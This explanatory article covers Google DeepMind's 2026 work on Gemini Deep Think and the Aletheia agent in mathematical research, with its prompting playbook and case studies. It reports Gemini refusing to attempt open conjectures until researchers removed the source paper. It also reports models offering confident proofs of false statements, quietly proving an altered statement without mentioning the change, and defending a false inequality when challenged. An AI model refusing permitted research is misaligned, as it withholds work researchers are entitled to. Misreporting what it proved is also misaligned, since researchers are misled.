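# Google DeepMind's February 2026 playbook for researchers working with Gemini Deep Think

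## What Google published in February 2026

Gemini Deep Think is a reasoning mode of Gemini, Google's family of large language models. It uses more computation than an ordinary chat reply and follows several lines of thought in parallel before answering. In February 2026 Google published two papers and a blog post about researchers who had used it on unsolved problems in mathematics, computer science, physics and economics. One paper contains a "playbook" of working methods. The other describes Aletheia, an agent (a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task) that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, built on Deep Think to do research mathematics.

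Four mathematical terms come up constantly in this work. An open problem is a question that nobody has answered. A conjecture is a statement that somebody has proposed as true but nobody has proved. Once proved, it becomes a theorem. A lemma is a smaller statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a bigger one. A counterexample is a case in which a statement fails, and one is enough to disprove the statement. For example, 9 is a counterexample to the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime.

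One of Google's own cases involves all four. Items arrive one at a time in random order, and an algorithm must immediately and permanently assign each one to one of several recipients. The "greedy" algorithm gives each item to whoever gains most from it then. How close greedy comes to the best possible division is an open problem. In 2015 a group of computer scientists conjectured, roughly, that a second copy of an item arriving at the end of the line adds no more on average than the item itself would add if it moved to the end. If proved, the conjecture would have served as a lemma in a larger argument that greedy achieves at least 56.7% of the best possible total. Gemini found a counterexample with three items and two recipients, which ruled out this route to 56.7% but did not settle the open problem.

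### How Deep Think works

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it gives an answer. In a proof, one wrong step near the start of that chain can invalidate everything after it. Deep Think pursues several hypotheses at the same time, according to Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. One branch might attempt a direct proof of a conjecture while another looks for a counterexample, and the second can continue if the first fails. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in the 11 February blog post *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, give only a rough diagram of the rest of the process: a wide search over possible solutions, a filter, a stage of deeper reasoning, and then lengthy checking by machines and people.

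Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Google can adjust the amount, and Luong and Mirrokni chart how scores change as it increases. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a test of written proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the January 2026 version of Deep Think improved steadily with more compute and reached about 90%, staying ahead of the July 2025 version throughout. Its progress was much less steady on FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises, where it reached 30% early, fell back, and finished near 38%. Both charts use a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the compute axis multiplies the amount of compute. More compute does help, but each further gain of a few points requires a larger increase, and on the harder exercises some increases lowered the score.

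Aletheia did better than Deep Think alone on both tests, scoring about 46% on the PhD-level exercises, and Luong and Mirrokni report that it needed less compute. It drafts a solution, then repeatedly checks and revises it, and can report that it failed to find one. Good scores on these exercises are only indirect evidence of how it would do on open problems, which have no known answers to grade against.

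### The two papers and the blog post

The techniques paper, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, came first, in early February. It has 37 authors, beginning with the computer scientist David Woodruff. Some are Google researchers who build reasoning systems on top of Gemini, and others are academics who worked with the model or checked its output. Luong and Mirrokni count 18 research problems and say about half of the results are aimed at strong conferences, with one already accepted at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

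Woodruff and colleagues set out to show how researchers have worked successfully with Gemini, so they selected successful cases and then looked for what those cases had in common. This is a reasonable way to collect techniques but a poor way to learn how often they work, because a researcher who did the same things and got nowhere would not have supplied a case study.

The second paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), describes a test of Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It reports that Aletheia solved four open questions autonomously. It also describes a paper on "eigenweights", certain constants in arithmetic geometry, that AI generated without human intervention, and another on systems of interacting particles that people and AI produced together. The first version went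 online on 10 February and the second two days later. The third, of 6 March, added a summary of results on FirstProof, a set of research-level questions that mathematicians assembled to test AI.

The first paper has 37 authors and the second has 28, with none in common. Woodruff and colleagues treat Gemini as something like a bright junior colleague who needs direction and whose work needs checking, while Feng and colleagues wanted to see how far an agent could get alone. Advice on what to type is mostly in the techniques paper. The Aletheia paper is the better source on reliability and record-keeping. In it, Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card" that shows who contributed what.

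Thang Luong and Vahab Mirrokni led the research as a whole, and their blog post presents both papers to a general audience. Google makes the product, and parts of the post read like a company announcement, with talk of a "fundamental shift" in how scientists work. Luong and Mirrokni are more restrained about the importance of the mathematics. They grade the results on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means publishable quality, and claim no results at level 3 ("major advance") or level 4 ("landmark breakthrough").

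### The playbook

The word "playbook" comes from Section 2 of the techniques paper, which draws general methods from the case studies and ends with a summary titled "The AI-Assisted Research Playbook". The section covers seven topics.

| Topic | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Iterative prompting | Refines the question over many exchanges and splits a large problem into parts small enough to check |
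| Cross-field transfer | Asks for theorems and tools from distant branches of mathematics |
| Counterexample search | Has the model try to break a statement as well as prove it |
| Rigor checks | Has the model confirm that a theorem's conditions hold, and hands over routine algebra, limits and integrals |
| External validation of theorems | Asks for every outside theorem a proof relies on, looks each one up, and feeds the exact wording back |
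| Automated feedback | Sets up a loop in which the model proposes a formula, writes code to test it, and receives the errors |
| Collaboration dynamics | Picks out the promising ideas, decides which definitions and papers the model sees, and verifies the result |

Much of this would be sound advice for working with a human colleague, but some of it addresses quirks of the model. For example, Gemini sometimes declined to attempt a proof because it recognized from the paper it was given that the statement was an open conjecture. The remedy was to give it only the problem and its definitions, without the paper.

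Only automated feedback requires software around the model. Everything else on the list works in a chat window, which is how the researchers got most of their results. Several results came from a single prompt, but many took a long exchange in which the researcher supplied a plan, tested the pieces and steered the model. The informal name for this is "vibe-proving".

### Which models did the work

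The work is harder to repeat than it may look from the chat window, because in most cases the researchers used an internal Google version of Deep Think. Google had specially trained this version and ran it with a long chain of further calls in which the model verified candidate answers. In some cases the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro or another public model. For the review of a cryptography preprint, one of the best-known cases, they used an internal Google model.

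The published prompts are also incomplete. Woodruff and colleagues added a standing instruction to be mathematically rigorous and to check answers thoroughly, but they chose not to publish its wording and printed a placeholder instead. Feng and colleagues released all the prompts and outputs behind the Aletheia paper.

So an outsider can copy the playbook's techniques but cannot rerun most of the cases. If a researcher gives a printed prompt to a public model and gets a bad proof, the cause could be the technique, the weaker model, the missing instruction or the lack of verification calls, and one failed attempt isn't enough to tell which. The researcher can substitute for the verification calls manually by pasting the proof into a fresh conversation, asking for errors, and repeating the process. The cases that used public models are the fairest guide to what to expect without Google's internal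 tools, though public models have improved a good deal since February.

### What an outside researcher can use now

Google opened Gemini 3 Deep Think to subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, on 4 December 2025. It announced a major upgrade in 2026 (*Gemini 3 Deep Think*). The model's score rose from 41.0% to 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 45.1% to 84.6% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Google also made Deep Think available for the first time through its API, which lets researchers' own programs call a model, but only to selected researchers, engineers and companies, who had to apply.

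In October 2026, Google added Deep Think to the cheaper AI Pro plan, as Li (2026) reported in *Gemini app limiting what models free & AI Plus users can access*. Google's help page, *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, describes Deep Think as the option for "maximum parallel reasoning". There is no fixed number of questions, because each request uses part of an allowance according to the computation it takes. Deep Think uses the allowance faster than ordinary chat. AI Pro's allowance is four times that of a free account, and AI Ultra's is 20 or 80 times that of a free account, depending on the version.

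AI Ultra starts at $100 a month in the United States, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*. Its usage limits can change, which matters to anyone planning a long vibe-proving session. On 4 December, McNeal (2026) reported in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* that subscribers were complaining their quotas had shrunk by about 40% since the start of the month.

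It is unclear which model subscribers now get under the name Deep Think. In June 2026, Google still listed "3 Pro Deep Think" among the benefits of AI Ultra. Gemini 4 Argon reached Pro and Ultra subscribers on 13 October, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026), and Gemini 4 Carbon reached Ultra subscribers on 10 November. The October help page gives no version for the Deep Think option, so it doesn't show whether Deep Think has moved to Gemini 4. Researchers who intend to publish should record the date of each session and the model name the app displays.

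The public Gemini 4 models are the simplest option for automated feedback, which needs an API. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists both Argon and Carbon at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens from 1 December 2026 at the standard global rate (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Carbon looks like the natural choice for proofs because Keverenge describes it as using more tokens to explore a problem and check its own work, but it is not the system behind most of the February cases.

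Google DeepMind now has two newer systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2. On 5 December 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported, in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), that they had proved a case of a 1984 conjecture about how badly unique factorization fails in certain number systems. The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The one human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, who also co-wrote the February paper on Aletheia. Both systems run on an unreleased version of Gemini 4.

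## Choosing a problem and dividing the work

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) favor problems that a person can break into steps and check one at a time. They also report good results on conjectures that a small counterexample could refute, on formulas that a program can compare with known numerical values, and on problems where the researcher already has a strategy and needs the model to fill in the derivations. Problems that may need a theorem from a distant field are good candidates too.

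In most of these cases, someone can easily check whether the model is right. This matters because Gemini makes small errors and presents them confidently. Woodruff and colleagues saw it drop constraints, misapply theorems and flip inequality signs. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right 98% of the time, independently of the other steps. A fifty-step proof would then be entirely correct only about 36% of the time. If the researcher can check each step and ask again whenever one fails, the same model has a good chance of finishing the proof. Small counterexamples are even easier to check. The one Gemini found for the greedy algorithm has three items, so a person can check all six possible orders of arrival by hand.

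The case for problems that cross fields rests on the breadth of the model's knowledge. Feng and colleagues think frontier models have much shallower knowledge of any one subject than a specialist, but cover far more subjects than any person. In one case study, Gemini had to prove that moving a set of points into a more regular arrangement never lengthens the shortest network connecting them. It used the Kirszbraun extension theorem, which is about extending maps that do not stretch distances. Woodruff and colleagues think human experts might have overlooked this theorem.

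The playbook expresses more doubt about derivations that run for many pages with no easily checked step, problems that need an entirely new mathematical framework, and problems where nothing signals progress until the very end. According to the playbook, such problems "exceed the autonomous capabilities of current models" and need some human orchestration. A researcher can still attempt them, but should expect to do more of the work.

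Feng and colleagues report that many Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than especially hard. A neglected question within reach of existing techniques is therefore a better choice than a famous one that experts have attacked for decades. It also helps if the question has only one reasonable reading, because Aletheia tended to pick the one that was easiest to answer.

### How the list has aged

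The doubts about long derivations and new frameworks date from February 2026 and quickly became outdated. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about functions that encode how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Anthropic's models had produced it in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Length alone is evidently no longer a barrier, so Woodruff and colleagues' expectation about long proofs no longer holds. Their reason for preferring checkable problems still does, because Lean checks every line of such a proof.

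AI can now find new approaches too. One old problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. In 2026 OpenAI proved that five are not enough. Its proof shows that any valid coloring with five colors would lead to a special, better-behaved kind of five-coloring, and then that no coloring of this kind exists. Mathematicians had studied similar colorings before, but using them to reach a conclusion about all colorings was new. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had expected to find that OpenAI had searched for a larger network.

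That is a new combination of existing ideas, so it is not quite a framework built from scratch. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems, may come closer. Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz in *The Mathocalypse*. She had worked on the conjecture for years and found "a completely new bizarre code" in the proof.

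Anthropic and OpenAI got these results with their own models. A mathematician with a chat interface and a few free weeks may not be able to match them, but the February list of suitable problems is still a sensible place for that person to start.

### The junior collaborator and the advisor

Woodruff and colleagues think of Gemini as a "bright junior collaborator," and directing it takes work throughout a project. Gemini can quickly produce many mathematical statements, and the researcher has to pick the ones worth pursuing, narrow the question, and correct mistakes as the work continues. Luong and Mirrokni call this the "Advisor" model, in which a person guides the AI through repeated rounds of vibe-proving to test intuitions and refine proofs.

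The two accounts differ slightly on who checks the work. Luong and Mirrokni write that Gemini handles "knowledge retrieval and rigorous verification" so that scientists can concentrate on ideas, while Woodruff and colleagues leave it to the researcher to confirm that a proof is correct. In a case study on networks of simple classifiers, the researchers fixed a mistake near the end of one of Gemini's proofs, and Gemini later found a flaw they had missed in the theorem. Gemini is clearly useful as an extra checker, but the Aletheia results give little reason to rely on it alone, since that agent checked all its own work and still returned many wrong answers.

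In all the cases, people chose the starting point and verified the result, but how much they steered the model in between varied a great deal. Woodruff and colleagues describe "strong human orchestration" as common to their most successful collaborations, and conclude that the successes were "not achieved autonomously". Some of their own cases don't fit this account well. For the greedy counterexample, the researcher gave Gemini the 2015 paper and asked it to find an open question there and solve it. Gemini chose the conjecture, built the example and did the calculations in a single response. The researchers had chosen the paper, and afterward they checked the arithmetic. Calling that strong orchestration would make the term cover almost any use of the model.

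### Eigenweights: three questions and a complete answer

The paper on eigenweights is the clearest case of AI doing the mathematics alone. In 1958 Friedrich Hirzebruch published a principle connecting certain curved spaces with simpler partner spaces. Particular numbers that describe the geometry of a curved space are a fixed multiple of the same numbers for its partner. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang were working on an arithmetic version of this principle. Their formula involves derivatives of an L-function, which encodes arithmetic information, and the eigenweights determine which combination of derivatives to take. They had calculated some eigenweights but had no general formula for them.

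The project began almost by accident. Feng, Yun and Zhang already knew the answer for one family of eigenweights, which became a problem in an internal Google benchmark. No model could solve it at first, but the attempts improved as Google increased the inference-time compute. The version of Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad finally found the answer. The three preferred its solution to their own and replaced the proofs in their paper.

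Aletheia then received the general problem as three questions, one for each of the families of symmetry groups labeled A, C and D. For type A, it used Atiyah–Bott localization, which reduces a calculation over a whole space to contributions from a few special places. It combined this with identities from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the three mathematicians. It adapted the same tools for types C and D. All three answers were fully correct and settled several questions the earlier paper had left open.

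People asked the questions and wrote the final paper, but they contributed none of its mathematical content. The problem suited this division of work unusually well because there was a definite formula to find, and they could compare it with the eigenweights that Feng, Yun and Zhang had already calculated.

### Independent sets: the AI's plan and the humans' proof

Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo ended up reversing one of the playbook's standard techniques, in which the researcher supplies a strategy and the model fills in the details. They wanted lower bounds on a weighted count of the independent sets in a network. An independent set is a set of points in which no two are directly connected.

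They first asked Deep Think to prove an inequality that they needed to generalize a known bound, and it succeeded. Aletheia could also solve this problem, as could OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro after some back and forth. They then gave several models the same prompt for a harder version with two types of molecule, in which molecules of different types do not repel each other. They found only Aletheia's answer useful.

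Aletheia's answer was an outline containing a suggestion to work with "dual sets", proposed ways to reduce the problem to simpler ones, and statements of several key lemmas. Lee and Seo turned this into a rigorous proof and found simpler arguments along the way. In some places they kept only the statement of a result and proved it themselves.

An outline like this is useful only to someone who can finish it. A researcher without Lee and Seo's knowledge of the field would have had a list of plausible lemmas and no good way to tell which were true. The case is a reason not to discard an incomplete answer too quickly, but also to work on problems close to one's expertise.

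### Robust decision processes: one better bound

AI had a much smaller role in a paper on robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process models repeated choice under uncertainty. An agent picks an action, and chance helps determine the situation it faces next. In the robust version, nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the aim is to find the plan that does best in the worst case. Computer scientists at ISTA, a research institute in Austria, studied policy iteration, a method that starts with one plan and keeps improving it. They wanted to prove that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however many digits the problem's numbers have.

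They could do this if a certain statement in number theory was true. Roughly, the statement is that combining given numbers in limited ways produces results in only a fairly small number of the ranges 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. The computer scientists asked number theorists for help, and the question eventually reached Carlo Pagano, who proved what they needed with Siegel's Lemma. This lemma guarantees that a system of linear equations with whole-number coefficients and more unknowns than equations has a whole-number solution that is not too large and not all zeros.

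Pagano's proof was good enough for the algorithm, but nobody knew whether its bound was the best possible. Pagano added the problem to Google's internal benchmark, where Deep Think found a valid proof. Aletheia found a different proof, again using Siegel's Lemma, with a better bound than any other attempt by a person or a model. The published paper uses Aletheia's argument. Feng and colleagues still classify the paper as primarily human, because the AI's part was small and the human authors could have supplied it themselves.

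This is a low-risk way to use a model. The main theorem was already established, so a failed attempt would have done little harm, and anyone could see whether a new bound improved on the old one.

Feng and colleagues also tried the prompts from all three papers on Deep Think without the Aletheia agent, using the same underlying model and similar total compute. Deep Think failed on all three eigenweight questions and on the harder of Lee and Seo's two problems. For the decision processes, it found a satisfactory bound that was weaker than Aletheia's. The two papers in which AI contributed most therefore depended on the agent.

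### How often this works

Feng and colleagues write that "success cases are rare". The three papers grew out of a wider effort to test models on research-level problems, and AI made no progress by itself on most of those problems. Feng and colleagues do not say how many problems the wider effort included, but they do give figures for the Erdős problems. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of the answers, and only 6.5% of those correctly addressed the intended question.

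Woodruff and colleagues collected only successes and give no comparable rate. They also have no comparison group of researchers who worked on similar problems in other ways. The case studies still show that these results were possible, since a correct proof remains correct however many failures came before it. But a reader cannot tell whether to expect one success in three attempts or one in three hundred.

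The collection is also weak evidence about which techniques cause success. Suppose giving the model a proof strategy makes no difference, but 80% of researchers do it anyway. About 80% of the successful cases will then include a strategy, and it will seem to have helped. Woodruff and colleagues would need to know how often researchers used a technique in failed attempts to tell whether it was useful or just popular.

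Some comparisons within a single case are more informative. When Gemini refused to attempt open conjectures, researchers got past the refusals by removing the paper, which changed the material given to the model but not the problem. Repeated runs would make even this comparison stronger, since a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next with the same prompt. Anyone who adopts the playbook can collect some of the missing evidence by listing every problem they try, including those they abandon after an hour.

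### How much direction newer models need

The best evidence against a general need for strong human direction comes from an algorithms paper of 23 November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026). In a network whose links each have a weight, such as a length, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had an algorithm that uses random choices to find one in linear time, meaning that its expected running time grows in proportion to the number of links. The paper gives the first linear-time algorithm that makes no random choices.

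The three authors credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they described those ideas as "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the argument themselves. Feng and colleagues warn that mathematicians have an incentive to overstate AI's contribution because it brings publicity, so such statements deserve some caution. These authors, however, were giving up credit for a major result in their own field.

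This is another reported success, and it has the same main weakness as the February case studies. It doesn't show how often the same approach fails. But one case is enough to show that hard problems don't always need a person to steer. Here, people only had to do the checking and explaining.

Other researchers used the same family of models to work on spanning trees but divided the work differently. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) records that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". The AI statement in *Tight Bounds for (1+ε)-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Trees in Doubling Metrics* (2026) describes a narrower role, in which the model helped to prove two theorems and tightened the running-time analysis of a third. Researchers still develop ideas in dialogue with models,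 even in an area where a model has produced the main ideas for a major result with very little help.

As models do more of the proving, people may spend more time working out what the proofs mean. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026, and Aaronson wrote the next day that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed Astra's help to read it. She had the model piece together basic claims from passages scattered across the text.

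Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, found signs of a broader pattern by comparing AI accounts of 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The human papers scored 1.18 standard deviations higher on explaining methods and 1.09 higher on raising questions for later research, and they gave more attention to assumptions and limits. The AI accounts put more emphasis on having solved the problem and on linking different fields. Ding scored the texts with statistical models based largely on wording, so the study measures how results were presented, not how people or models reached them. It does suggest which parts of a paper a human author should expect to strengthen.

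The evidence is very different for research without a precise target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional credit for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

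The agents' main weakness was judgment. They had ideas much like the original authors' but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

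A human advisor might well have caught several of these mistakes, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test that, because none of their runs included a person who could redirect the agent. The study cannot support a general failure rate, because it covered only two papers and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat on one of the papers used GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have since released stronger models. The repeat produced nearly all the same failures, so they were not specific to one model or one piece of software.

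Success on the spanning-tree problem was defined exactly, as an algorithm that always gives the right answer in linear time. Neither machine-learning question had such a definition, so someone had to decide what evidence would settle it and when to abandon an approach. This probably explains more of the difference between the two results than the age of the models does, though nobody has yet run the same models on both kinds of problem under the same conditions.

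Choosing the question is even harder to hand over to AI. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five complete papers on them. AI reviewers rated the papers as borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so the exact ratings mean little. It is more useful for someone planning a project to know that, in the development runs, the kind of research the agent produced varied with the one or two sentences a person had written to set the area.

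## Writing the first prompt

The prompt "prove this conjecture" implies that the conjecture is true. Woodruff and colleagues found that Gemini tends to support whatever position the prompt takes, which they call confirmation bias. If the statement is false, the model will often try to prove it anyway and cover the gaps with "hand-wavy" arguments. They recommend asking it to "prove or refute" the statement instead, which Luong and Mirrokni call balanced prompting. A counterexample then counts as a full answer, so the prompt puts less pressure on the model to force a proof.

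### The Courtade–Kumar conjecture

The advice comes from Adel Javanmard, who used Gemini on a problem about noisy signals. A sender has a string of random bits, and a noisy channel flips each one with probability α. The sender can keep only one bit, calculated from the original string, and wants it to carry as much information as possible about the noisy string. It could be a majority vote of all the bits, for example, or a record of whether the number of ones is odd. Courtade and Kumar conjectured that nothing beats copying one bit of the string and ignoring the rest. If X is the original string, Y the noisy one and b the rule for choosing the bit, the conjecture is that

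I(b(X); Y) ≤ 1 − H(α), where H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α).

Here, I is the information the chosen bit carries about Y, and H(α) is the uncertainty the noise adds to a single bit. When the channel flips 11% of the bits, H(α) is about 0.5, so a copied bit carries about half a bit of information.

Javanmard gave Gemini the 2014 paper on the conjecture and asked whether it could prove the statement "or make progress on it". Gemini replied that the conjecture was still open and answered a smaller question from the same paper. Courtade and Kumar had proved a weaker inequality about the sum of the information that the chosen bit carries about each noisy bit separately, but only for rules that produce both outputs equally often. Gemini extended their proof to all rules. Many of its steps were cryptic, and the researchers had to ask for explanations and assemble the final proof themselves.

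Gemini made a more serious mistake when Javanmard supplied a second paper, which proved the conjecture for very noisy channels. After several rounds of prompting, Gemini claimed to have extended the result to a wider range of noise. Its argument relied on a standard inequality that limits how sharply a function can spike if it is built from products of at most k bits. Gemini applied this to functions built from products of at least k bits, where it is false. It defended the claim when challenged. After more questions, it wrote out a proof in which the researchers found a reversed inequality sign. Gemini then acknowledged the mistake and eventually found another proof that avoided it.

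Balanced prompting might not have prevented this, because Gemini introduced the false inequality itself, without being asked to prove it, while working toward a result the researchers wanted.

Gemini also did not go along with some leading questions. Javanmard proposed widening the set of candidate solutions to make the problem easier, then asked Gemini to argue that the best candidate must be a copied bit. Gemini called the approach "exceptionally insightful and elegant" but pointed out that the best candidate in the wider set might not correspond to any real rule. It later found a counterexample to another suggestion from the researchers. Woodruff and colleagues conclude that Gemini is good at explaining why a precise idea fails, so it helps to state a claim exactly.

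The playbook says that neutral wording improved performance "significantly" but gives no figures. The prompts it prints from this case ask for a proof, progress or an opinion on a strategy. It doesn't print a "prove or refute" version for readers to compare with them.

Chen, Gohari and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture in September, in *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture*, and verified the whole proof in Lean. The team included Javanmard, Woodruff and Mirrokni. Their proof tracks how uncertainty about the chosen bit grows as the noise increases, and uses induction, splitting the set of all strings in two by the value of one bit. Gemini had tried an induction with the same split on a related conjecture for the techniques paper but could not complete it. Vu Khac Ky and Tuan Tran published an independent proof in *Dictators are most informative* (2026).

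Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026), in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*, gave another proof and also considered a sender who can keep several bits. According to Chen and colleagues, Mahdavifar and Beirami found counterexamples, for eight or more bits, to the natural guess that copying bits is still best, and they conjecture that the guess is right for two to seven. A prompt asking for a proof would look almost the same for one bit as for eight, even though the eight-bit statement is false.

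### How often models prove false statements

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured this directly. They used GPT-5-mini to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false theorems. One original problem, for example, was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is wrong. A medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad refined the false statements and threw out the obviously false ones, leaving 504.

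GPT-5 did best but still offered a proof of the false statement 29.0% of the time. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched human labels in 95% of a sample of 250.

Most models were more likely to "prove" a false version of a theorem when they couldn't prove the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 33.3% of the time when it could prove the original and 56.4% of the time when it couldn't. A researcher with an open problem should expect a rate closer to the higher figure, since the model may not be able to solve the problem.

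Petrov and colleagues then added an instruction to check whether the statement was unprovable and, if so, to try to recover the correct problem. This reduced DeepSeek's rate by 34.1 percentage points, the largest improvement, but did not eliminate false proofs. The standard prompt already included an instruction to admit being unsure of a step, so asking the model to question the statement itself seems to help beyond a general request for honesty.

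Most of the improvement came from answers in which the model corrected the statement and proved the corrected version without mentioning the change. A researcher who reads only the proof could easily miss this, so the proved statement is worth comparing with the one in the prompt.

In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself. This increased the rate of false proofs by up to 15.6 percentage points. If Gemini suggests a lemma, it is therefore safer to test the lemma in a new conversation without saying where it came from.

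These experiments used competition problems and 2025 models, and tested a warning, not the words "prove or refute". Later evidence shows the same problem in research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) introduces BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements based on research papers from February to April 2026, and reports that models still "frequently claim to prove false statements". By then the best model scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and 74% on research-level questions with definite answers.

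Bias can also come from the text around the question. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on law, medicine, finance and robotics. It kept the facts the same but slanted the question, added a slanted premise before it, or did both. Even models that scored well on each version did not reliably give the same answer across versions. The tests did not cover mathematics, but they suggest that asking a model to "prove or refute" a conjecture will help less after a paragraph explaining why the conjecture must be true.

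When a lot depends on the answer, a researcher can ask for a proof in one conversation and a refutation in another. If the model claims success in both, at least one of the arguments is wrong.

### Supplying the literature

The playbook recommends giving the model relevant papers, because Woodruff and colleagues found that this greatly improved its proofs in specialized fields. In the Courtade–Kumar case, for example, Gemini found the smaller question in Courtade and Kumar's paper and answered it by adapting methods from it.

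But a question left open in an old paper may have been answered since. Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi gave Gemini a 1998 paper that proves a lower bound on the number of perfect matchings in certain networks, and asked it to improve the bound. A perfect matching pairs off all the points in a network along its links. Gemini improved the bound slightly, but after the techniques paper appeared, Leonid Gurvits pointed out that he had already answered the question years earlier. Anyone starting from an old paper should also give Gemini later work that cites it.

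Supplying the paper can also lead Gemini to refuse to work on a statement that the paper marks as open. The remedy is to remove the paper, which Woodruff and colleagues call "context de-identification." They also recommend this when Gemini abandons a promising approach because the approach needs an advanced theorem. They met both problems in the case that Gemini eventually solved with Kirszbraun's theorem.

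### The Steiner tree conjecture

The Steiner tree problem is to connect a set of points with the shortest network, adding extra junctions where they shorten it. For example, two sides of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 connect its three corners with a total length of 2, but lines from each corner to the center connect them with a total length of about 1.73.

The conjecture is about points that come from graphs. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines called edges. Each edge becomes a point in a high-dimensional space, with a 1 in the coordinates for its two ends and a 0 everywhere else. The points for two edges are √2 apart if the edges share an end, and 2 apart otherwise. In a star graph, all the edges share one central dot, so every two points are √2 apart. Karthik C. S., a computer scientist at Rutgers University, and several colleagues conjectured that the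 star gives the shortest Steiner tree of any graph with the same number of edges. They had checked this by computer for up to ten edges.

At Karthik's request, Woodruff gave the paper to Google's internal Gemini model, which suggested two approaches. Karthik's team had already tried one, which was to reshape a graph step by step until it became a star. The other used Kirszbraun's theorem, which Karthik had not seen connected to Steiner trees before. The model dropped this idea because the theorem's proof is "non-elementary", although Karthik had never asked for an elementary proof.

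Karthik then tried Gemini Ultra in its standard thinking mode, without Deep Think. With the same prompt and the paper, it repeatedly refused on the grounds that the problem was open. Once Karthik removed the paper and supplied only the statement and definitions, it offered a loose argument and filled in the gaps he pointed out. The result was still somewhat informal. Karthik finally showed it a summary of the internal model's answer, including the reason for abandoning Kirszbraun's theorem, and Gemini completed the proof:

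1. Match each point from the given graph with a point from the star. Points from the given graph are at least √2 apart and points from the star are exactly √2 apart, so the matching never increases a distance.
2. Use Kirszbraun's theorem to extend the matching to the whole space, still without increasing any distance. This step is necessary because the shortest network may contain extra junctions, which the original matching does not cover.
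3. Apply the extended map to every point and junction in the shortest network for the given graph, keeping the same links. The new network connects all the star's points, and none of its links is longer than before.
4. The star's shortest network is at most as long as this new one, so it is at most as long as the given graph's.

Removing the paper got the public model started, but the model finished only after Karthik gave it the internal model's idea. A researcher with only the public model might have been left with the informal argument.

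### What removing the paper costs

Removing the paper did little harm here because the proof uses none of the paper's partial results. In the Courtade–Kumar case, doing the same would have removed the methods that Gemini adapted.

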